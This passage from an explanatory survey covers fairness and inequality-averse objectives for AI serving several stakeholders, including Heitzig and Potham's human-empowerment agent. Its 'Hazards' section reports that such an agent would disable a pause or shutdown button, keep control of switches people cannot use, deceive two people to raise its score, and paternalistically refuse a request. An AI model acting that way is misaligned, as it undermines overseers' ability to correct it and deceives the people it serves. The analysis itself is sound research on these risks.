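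Surprisingly, training on the minimum rarely produced the highest minimum. This is probably because it learns from only one group's reward at a time, so APPA's lead may come partly from being easier to optimize. The tests also left out the obvious alternative, a Kolm-Pollak measure with a fixed, moderate κ, so they can't show whether tracking each group's history improves on it.

### A few policies for every exponent

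Even when the stakeholders' scores are comparable, people may not agree on ε. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that a small change in the exponent of the power mean can lead to a very different best policy. The choice between P and Q, for example, flips at an ε of about 0.65. Their method computes a *portfolio*, a short list of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every ε from zero to infinity.

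"Nearly optimal" means reaching at least a chosen fraction c of the best achievable welfare. Q alone is a portfolio with c = 0.83, because its worst case is ε = 0, where it scores 2.5 and P scores 3. P alone reaches only c = 0.4, because under the minimum its score is 0.4 times Q's.

The algorithm starts with strong inequality aversion and works down. For N stakeholders its first exponent is

p = −ln(N) / ln(1/c)

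or about −13 for four stakeholders and c = 0.9. At this exponent a power mean is never more than 1/c times the lowest score, so the best policy here also reaches a fraction c of the best possible minimum. The algorithm then looks for a higher exponent q at which the policy is still good enough. It doesn't have to check the exponents in between, because a power mean never falls when its exponent rises. If the policy's welfare at p is at least c times the best welfare at q, the policy meets the standard everywhere from p to q. The algorithm adds the best policy at q to the list and repeats the search until it reaches the plain mean.

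Kim and colleagues prove that the length of the list grows at most in proportion to

ln(highest reward ÷ lowest reward) / ln(1/c)

The number of stakeholders doesn't appear in this bound. Halving the permitted shortfall from 10 to 5 percent roughly doubles the bound. All rewards must be positive, and the bound becomes useless as the lowest reward approaches zero. It therefore can't be applied to rewards learned from choices unless someone first justifies a zero point for each group.

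Kim and colleagues tested the method on a taxi serving four routes, on aid to 12 clusters of neighborhoods after a disaster, and on calls by health workers to mothers in India. The table gives the fraction of the best welfare reached at the least favorable exponent. The number in parentheses is how many times the method had to find the best policy for some exponent. The shortcut, their second method, repeatedly tests the middle of the range of exponents that its current list of policies seems to cover worst.

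| Task | Policies in the list | Main method | Shortcut | Random exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 5 | 1.000 (62) | 0.921 (5) | 0.889 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 (69) | 0.990 (7) | 0.953 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 (44) | 0.92 (3) | 0.65 |

Each search took little computation because the methods chose from a fixed set of policies that Kim and colleagues had trained beforehand. If every search needed a new training run, 69 searches could take a great deal of computation, and the shortcut would be more attractive. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best policy. In the taxi task, lengthening the list from three policies to eight lowered the fraction from 0.97 to 0.87, probably because training was too noisy to find the best policy.

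In the health task, a single policy already reached 0.924 at every exponent. But policies with near-optimal welfare can benefit different people, and the three policies on one list for this task helped different age and education groups. Someone at the health organization can compare those effects directly, which is easier than debating the value of ε.

### Asking people how averse they are

A designer could also ask the public. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 people in the United Kingdom for *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*. Participants read descriptions of five lives, from excellent to very poor, and rated each from 0 to 10 for life satisfaction. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

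Participants then acted as policymakers choosing between two policies. One gave everybody the same life, say a 6. The other gave some people a 4 and the rest an 8. Participants knew that the policy would affect them too, but not which life they would get. The share of people getting a 4 started at half, then fell to a fifth, a tenth, a hundredth, and so on down to one in a million, until the participant accepted the second policy. Participants also answered similar questions about a medical gamble with their own life.

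If someone is indifferent to a policy under which a share p of people lose and the rest gain, they count a loss (1 − p)/p times as much as the corresponding gain. In all three policy questions that didn't involve death, the median participant refused the policy when a fifth of people would lose and accepted it when a tenth would. Cooper and colleagues put the point of indifference between the two, at about 14 percent, so a loss counted about six times as much as a gain. In choices about their own lives, however, the median participant accepted a one-in-five chance of losing. Leaving out questions about death, 87 percent of participants were averse to inequality in society and 79 percent to personal risk. Neither attitude was related to their politics.

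These medians fit the Kolm-Pollak measure better than the other two. Each question set a gain of 2 points against a loss of 2 points, and the median answer was the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Under Kolm-Pollak, the loss counts e^(2κ) times as much as the gain at every level, so κ = 0.9 fits all three questions. An Atkinson measure would need an ε of about 3 for the worst lives and about 7 for the best. The odds offered were far apart, so κ could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.1, but even allowing for that imprecision, no single ε fits all three questions. At κ = 0.9, if two people start equal, no gain to one can make up for a loss of more than 0.77 points to the other.

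Cooper and colleagues used participants' answers to compute equally distributed equivalents for the whole country, where mean life satisfaction was 7.45:

| Based on | Average participant | Median participant |
|---|---|---|
| Personal gambles | 6.99 | 6.80 |
| Policy choices | 6.53 | 5.69 |

Judging by the policy choices, the loss from inequality was therefore equivalent to between 12 and 24 percent of the country's mean life satisfaction. Before averaging over participants, Cooper and colleagues rescaled everyone's answers to give them equal influence, which is another normalization that someone could dispute.

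The true figures may be lower. People tend to overweight small probabilities, and a standard correction for this reduced the gaps below 7.45 from 0.46–1.76 to 0.30–0.74. Participants may also have refused an unequal policy because they didn't want to be responsible for making some people worse off than under the alternative. This would help explain why 73 percent were more cautious for society than for themselves, when reasoning from behind a veil of ignorance would make them equally cautious. A κ of 0.9 per point of life satisfaction also can't be applied to learned rewards until someone works out how much life satisfaction a unit of reward is worth.

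### Misreporting

Stakeholders, unlike objectives, can lie about their scores, and any rule that gives extra weight to low scores gives them a reason to report low ones. In APPA, each group calculates its own rewards. Suppose two groups both have true rewards of 0.8, so their weights a_g are equal. If the first group subtracts 0.2 from every reward it reports, its weight rises to 0.88 and the other's falls to 0.12. Training then mainly favors the first group, even though both groups were equally well served before.

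This lie does not change which option wins under a plain sum, because subtracting a constant from one group's rewards lowers every option's total equally. But a group can still manipulate a sum by exaggerating the differences between its rewards for different options. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, under a sum, one labeler (a person who supplies choices for training) can sometimes ruin the outcome for everybody else by pretending to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody.

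They also give an example in which a labeler gains by lying under MaxMin-RLHF. One answer is worth 0.5 to each of two labelers. Another is worth 0.75 to the first labeler and 0.375 to the second. The rule picks the first answer because it has the higher minimum. But if the first labeler claims that the first answer is worth nothing to them, its minimum drops to 0, the rule picks the second answer instead, and the first labeler gains 0.25.

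A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, every strategyproof method sometimes achieves only about 1/k of the best possible average welfare. Their proof relies on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule can do little more than follow one voter, possibly chosen at random, or choose between two fixed options. For example, suppose each of ten labelers has a favorite answer worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all ten value another answer at 0.99. Following any one labeler produces a total welfare of 1, while the shared answer would produce 9.9.

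The paper's method estimates how much weight each labeler puts on every feature of an answer, such as brevity, and uses the median weight for each feature. A labeler who already values brevity more than the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. Labelers still have a small incentive to lie, but it shrinks as each of them supplies more data. This guarantee requires that the model be able to adjust each feature independently.

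The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, and this can hurt a minority. If four labelers put a weight of 0.1 on brevity and a fifth puts −1 on it, the mean is −0.12 and the median is 0.1. Under the median, the model will write short answers even though long ones would do more good in total. Adding more labelers in the same proportions doesn't help, so the method approaches the best average welfare only if people's weights are spread fairly evenly around their mean. Park and colleagues instead charge labelers in a way that makes honesty their best strategy, which is difficult to arrange with ordinary users.

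### People with several objectives each

When each stakeholder has several objectives, someone has to decide whether to combine the scores across people or across objectives first. Suppose an assistant scores 4 on speed and 0 on accuracy for one person, and 0 on speed and 4 on accuracy for another. Averaging across people first gives 2 on each objective, and the geometric mean of those scores is 2. Taking each person's geometric mean first gives 0 for both, and the average is 0.

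If people need both speed and accuracy, the second result is correct. One person gets a fast but wrong answer and the other gets a perfect answer too late, so the average of (2, 2) describes neither person's experience. Yet developers often average across people first without deciding to. When they train a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model on everyone's choices, each model averages across people before the developers combine the two objectives.

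Combining each person's scores first raises the question of whose formula to use. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Egalitarian* (Fleurbaey and Trannoy, 2003) proves that, as soon as people's preferences differ, the Pareto axiom conflicts with a seemingly harmless principle. The principle is that if one person has more of everything than another, moving a little of everything to the second person is an improvement. Preferences differ, for example, when one person counts a point of speed three times as much as a point of accuracy and another does the opposite.

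| Step | Person one | Person two | Why it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (5, 7) | (1, 5) | |
| 1 | (3, 6) | (3, 6) | Person one had more of both and gives (2, 1) |
| 2 | (5, 1) | (7, 5) | Both prefer it, by 16 to 15 and 22 to 21 |
| 3 | (6, 3) | (6, 3) | Person two had more of both and gives (1, 2) |
| 4 | (5, 7) | (1, 5) | Both prefer it, by 22 to 21 and 16 to 15 |

The four steps lead back to the starting point, so they cannot all be improvements. A designer can keep the Pareto axiom by combining each person's scores according to that person's own preferences and applying the transfer principle only to the combined scores. But these scores must then be comparable between people who value different things. Using one formula for everyone also avoids the contradiction, but it sometimes overrides a preference that everyone shares.

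### Voting on policies

Some designers may reject all such comparisons between people. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) do so in *Policy Aggregation* because a person's behavior can't reveal the scale of their rewards, and which policy has the highest sum of rewards depends on that scale. They propose voting instead, which uses only each person's ranking of the policies.

An agent has too many possible policies to list, so Alamdari and colleagues use volume instead of counting to rank them. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes it a point in a geometric shape containing all possible policies, including randomized ones. A policy's rank for one person is the fraction of the shape's volume taken up by policies that person likes less. These ranks can then be used in familiar voting rules such as the Borda count, which adds up a policy's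 ranks across people.

They also adapt a rule for protecting minorities, the *proportional veto core*, under which any 40 percent of the people can veto the 40 percent of policies they like least. Suppose an agent divides its time between two jobs, and three of its five users care only about the first job while the other two care only about the second. If an hour is worth the same to everybody, maximizing the plain sum gives all the time to the first job. Under the veto rule, the three users can reject any split that gives their job less than 60 percent of the time, and the other two can reject any split that gives theirs less than 40 percent, so only a 60–40 split remains.

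That split would stay the same even if an hour on the second job saved two lives and an hour on the first saved three people a few minutes. A method that ignores the scale of people's rewards can't respond to even an obvious difference like this. Voting also still relies on some comparisons between people. *Quantile fairness*, which did especially well in the tests by Alamdari and colleagues, looks for a policy that every person ranks above as large a share of the alternatives as possible. It applies the minimum to ranks, so it treats a given rank as equally good for everyone.

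Ranks also depend on which policies are possible. If the agent acquires many new ways of doing the first job badly, users who care about that job will rank every old policy above a larger share of the possible policies, although nothing has improved for them. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite a finding that ordinary RLHF implicitly follows the Borda count when it pools people's choices, so many developers already use a voting rule that gives people an incentive to lie about their preferences.

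Alamdari and colleagues also prove that the Borda count and some forms of approval voting are hard to compute, and they use integer programming to solve them. Good approximations exist for the veto core and for quantile fairness. All of these rules work in a space with one dimension for every pair of a situation and an action. That is manageable for a small planning problem, but for a language model every possible conversation is a different situation, so nobody could compute the volumes directly.

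## An agent designed to protect people's power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) bases an agent's objective on what people are able to do, whereas rewards, ratings and votes record what they want. The agent estimates how many possible goals each person could attain and tries to raise an inequality-averse total across people. It doesn't try to learn anyone's actual goals, because goals change and behavior doesn't reliably reveal them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, August 2026) recasts the proposal and derives most of its formulas from axioms.

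### From goals to bits

A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which a certain door is open. For each person and each possible goal, the agent estimates C, the discounted chance that the person would attain the goal if they had it. C is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is the expected value of C one step later, multiplied by a number slightly below 1 so that later success counts for less. The agent therefore needs a model of how people would pursue any goal, including the mistakes they would make.

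A person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. The exponent ζ is above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain, and no others, has log₂ k bits, which is 1 bit for two goals and 3 bits for eight. In general, 2^I is the effective number of goals the person can attain.

Everyone's chances of attaining a goal lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate the total by having enormous utilities. But the comparison between people still depends on the list of goals. Suppose a person can attain two goals, and the list splits one of them into four variants. They now have five goals and 2.3 bits instead of 1, but can't do anything new. Splitting everyone's goals in the same way would add the same number of bits to each person and do no harm, but splitting only one person's goals can change a ranking. Heitzig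 and Potham acknowledge the problem and suggest treating every state as a goal. The count then depends on how finely the agent's model divides the world into states.

### The transfer principle in reverse

Heitzig and Potham require the opposite of the Pigou-Dalton principle across one person's goals. Moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase the person's power. For example, when ζ is 2, two goals that each have a chance of 0.5 contribute 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 to the sum, while goals with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 contribute 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

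The agent is meant to make outcomes reliable. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has more control than someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each of which can lead to either of two goals. With ζ = 2, the first person has 1 bit of power, while the second, who can reach each of four goals with a chance of 0.5, has 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both would have 1 bit. Giving more weight to goals that can be reached reliably is not unfair, because goals, like an agent's objectives, are not people.

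But the person affected may well object, because the agent will count the change as a gain in their power even if their actual goal is the one whose chance falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

### The total across people

The agent combines everyone's power into

total = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where ξ is the inequality aversion parameter. Suppose plan P leaves two people with 1 and 5 bits, and plan Q leaves them with 2.5 bits each. At ξ = 1 the total is 0.91 for P and 1.5 for Q, so Q ranks higher.

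This is the Kolm-Pollak measure in bits. Since 2^(−ξI) equals e^(−κI) with κ = ξ ln 2, the total for n people is

ξ × equally distributed equivalent − log₂ n

Because bits are logarithms, this measure also ranks outcomes as an Atkinson measure of the effective number of goals would, with ε = 1 + ξ. Heitzig and Potham calculate that at ξ = 1, taking one option from someone who has many is acceptable if another person with equally many gains two, or if a person with twice as many gains five.

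The term log₂ n appears because the formula, like the soft minimum, adds the exponentials instead of averaging them. Every additional person therefore lowers the total, however powerful that person is. One person with 3 bits of power gives a total of 3, while ten people with 5 bits each give 1.68. An agent that could influence births would have a reason to prevent them. If the sum left out the dead, a death would raise the total, so the designer would have to keep dead people in the sum with little or no power. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in very large settings but leave them open.

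### Axioms for the total

Heitzig and Potham begin with anonymity, continuity, separability and the requirement that more power for anyone count as better. The ranking must then come from a sum Σ f(I). Three further axioms determine the rest:

- *Delay invariance* requires that delaying all goals equally not change how two situations rank. A common delay multiplies every C by the same factor, which subtracts the same number of bits from everyone. This is translation invariance again, so f must be linear or exponential.
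- *Disempowerment focus* requires that adding a person with unlimited power not change the total. So f(I) must approach zero as I grows, which leaves only −2^(−ξI).
- *Additivity* applies to a person living alone in a world with two independent parts. The total must be the sum of the totals for the two parts, which gives the logarithm outside the sum.

They also add either the Pigou-Dalton principle or a limit on trade-offs between people, to exclude the plain sum and exponentials that favor the powerful. But the disempowerment focus axiom already excludes both, because a person with unlimited power would make either total infinite. Anyone who accepts this axiom must also accept inequality aversion, although the axiom doesn't mention transfers.

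The derivation has a gap. The 2026 version requires every state to satisfy at least one possible goal, so in every state some goal has a C of 1. This means that one state's chances can't all be lower than another's by the same factor. Delay invariance, read literally, therefore never applies, and f does not have to be exponential. The 2025 version required only that every possible course of events attain some goal, which is weaker and would avoid the problem.

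### A person's last choice

Heitzig and Potham prove that the total protects a person's last choice between two options. Suppose one person and k others have 1 bit of power each. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, reducing the first person to 0 bits lowers the total, however much the others gain.

Before the change, these people contribute (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ) to the sum of exponentials, which is at most 1 if k + 1 is at most 2^ξ. Afterward, the person with 0 bits contributes 2^0 = 1, and the others add a positive amount. People whose power doesn't change contribute the same amount before and after. The sum is therefore larger, and the total is lower because of the minus sign in front of the logarithm.

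At ξ = 1 this protects a person against the gains of one other person, because the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 before the change and always more than 1 after it. At ξ = 3 it protects against the gains of seven others. This is another form of the Kolm-Pollak limit on compensation. When k + 1 people start with equal power, the gains of k of them can never make up for the remaining person's loss of log₂(k + 1)/ξ bits or more.

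The protection weakens quickly as the group grows. At ξ = 1 with two others, taking away one person's last choice raises the total once both others have more than 2 bits. With 999 others, it raises the total once each of them gains about 0.0015 bits, which is like going from 2 attainable goals to 2.002. Protecting one person against the gains of 8 billion others would take a ξ of about 33, and the agent would then rank most outcomes by the least powerful person alone.

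In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 because of this protection. The 2026 version leaves ξ open and acknowledges that its aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defends it by appealing to minimal individual rights. ξ = 1 seems too weak to secure such rights in a large population.

### Time and risk

To judge a course of action, the agent combines the totals at all future times t:

long-term power = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−η × totalₜ))^ρ]

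Here E is the average over chance, γ discounts later times, η sets the aversion to inequality over time, and ρ sets the aversion to risk. With η = ρ = 1 and no discounting, a total of 0 now and 4 later gives −0.09, while a steady 2 gives 1. With the same settings, an even chance of 0 or 4 at a single moment is worth 0.91, while a certain 2 is worth 2. The axioms would also allow the agent to be neutral toward inequality and risk, or to seek them, but Heitzig and Potham want it to avoid both. The usual backward planning works only when ρ = 1.

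Combining power across people before combining it across time has the drawback of ignoring whether the same person always has the least. Suppose one person has 1 bit of power and another has 3, both now and later. The long-term value would be the same if they swapped places halfway through, even though without the swap one person stays at the bottom throughout. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first combines each person's power over their lifetime, which ranks the swap higher if ξ is above 1. They chose to combine across people first mainly for practical reasons, such as being able to measure humanity's power at a given moment.

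The preference for reliability can also work against fair chances. In Diamond's example, one of two people can receive an indivisible good. Here, each can already attain one goal, and the good would add another. If the first person receives it, the two can attain 2 and 1 goals, so the sum of exponentials at ξ = 1 is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Before a coin toss, each has an effective 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 goals, and the sum is 1.6. The agent prefers the lower sum, so it would rather give the good to one of them outright. At ξ = 3 it would prefer the toss.

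### Maximizing softly

The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β × value), rather than always taking the action with the highest value. At β = 5, an action one bit worse than the best is 1/32 as likely. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a seminar on the 2025 paper, Heitzig argued that full maximization would guarantee that the agent didn't disempower humanity, as long as its model of the world and the definition of power were right. This soft maximization is a precaution in case either is wrong.

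It also removes the guarantee. If 100 actions are each one bit worse than the best one, an agent with β = 5 will take one of them about 76 percent of the time. Heitzig and Potham point out that an agent with a switch that destroys the world would always have some chance of using it.

### Predicted behavior

Heitzig and Potham work out what such an agent would do in simple cases. It would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes with long menus. In their model the best number is about

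(e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1)

where b measures how reliably the person picks the option they want. At b = 3 and ζ = 2, this is 19 options, which the person chooses among correctly 53 percent of the time. That gives 2.4 bits, while a menu of 100 would give only 1.5.

The agent would also ask people to confirm their orders. If a person makes a mistake 10 percent of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1 percent, acting at once gives C = 0.89 for the goal they want. Asking for confirmation once raises C to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly. The 2025 version left out part of the loss from waiting and recommended asking twice. The agent would make binding commitments, such as labeling its buttons, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. It would usually follow social norms for similar reasons.

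When dividing a resource between two people, the agent would usually choose an equal split. Suppose m units give a person f(m) bits. Equal shares are best if f has diminishing returns or is linear, as when each unit gives a person one more independent yes-or-no choice. An unequal split can be better if returns increase steeply. With f(m) = m² and one unit to divide, Heitzig and Potham find that at ξ = 1 the agent would give everything to one person. This makes the sum of exponentials, which the agent minimizes, 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, compared with 1.68 for equal shares. Equal shares become best again if ξ rises to 4, or if there are two units to divide. So the agent concentrates resources when they are too scarce to do much good in small amounts, as a hospital might in a crisis.

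### Hazards

The objective gives the agent a reason to protect itself. Heitzig and Potham consider a person with 100 attainable goals while the agent is running and 90 while it isn't. Enabling a pause button adds one goal, pausing the agent. The agent leaves the button enabled only if it expects to be paused less than about one eleventh of the time, so it disables the button when people are most likely to use it. It would almost always disable a button that destroys it, because the loss of attainable goals would be permanent.

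The 2025 version made disabling both buttons seem rarer. In its example, the agent expects a 1 percent chance per step that the person will use each button, and the person can achieve 100 goals with the agent's help. The paper concluded that the agent would disable both buttons only if the person could achieve about one goal without that help. The 2026 equations put the threshold at about 49 goals.

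The agent may also gain power for itself. In one example from Heitzig and Potham, it opens a series of boxes full of switches that each control part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The agent hands over the ones they can read and keeps the rest, because passing on switches that people can't use would only delay opening the next box. It ends up controlling more of the world than people do, and the objective does not penalize this.

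Another example involves deception. Two people each decide whether to cooperate or defect:

| Choices | First person's chance of success | Second person's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only the first defects | 1 | 1/3 |
| Only the second defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each person does better by cooperating if they expect the other to defect, so if the agent can make each believe that the other will defect, both will cooperate. At ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the total is then −1.83, compared with −3.32 if their beliefs are correct and only one defects. The agent therefore gains by misleading both people. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing any difference between what people believe about each other and what the agent predicts.

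Ignoring people's actual goals can also make the agent paternalistic. In another example, the agent can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person has 100 attainable goals and the agent discounts the future by 1 percent per step, it will provide the pill only if the chance that they take it is below about one in a million per step. It would refuse even someone who wanted the pill after careful thought. Power is also only part of what people care about, and a person in constant pain may be able to attain as many goals as one who is comfortable.

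### Experiments

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small gridworld with one simulated person behind a locked door. They set ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and β = 5, and didn't tell the agent where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the agent learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way, so the objective can lead to useful help even when the agent isn't given the person's goal. But with one person, the total is ξ times that person's power, so the experiment couldn't test aversion to inequality between people. The 2026 version leaves experiments to a forthcoming companion paper.

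In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), an assistant learned to maximize the *empowerment* of one simulated user while a bystander pursued goals in the same five-by-five grid. Empowerment is an older measure of how much someone's actions influence what happens next. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, this one reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 56 percent of layouts, depending on what it was able to do. In one layout it left the bystander trapped in a corner, because moving the box that blocked the way would not have helped the user.

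Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant on the plain sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. It also lowered the user's reward.

An inequality-averse total would give a trapped bystander more weight than a plain sum does. Suppose freeing the bystander raises their power from 0 to 1 bit and lowers the user's from 3 to 2. The plain sum stays at 3 bits, but Heitzig and Potham's total at ξ = 1 rises from −0.17 to 0.42. Nobody appears to have trained an agent on that total in a setting with more than one person.
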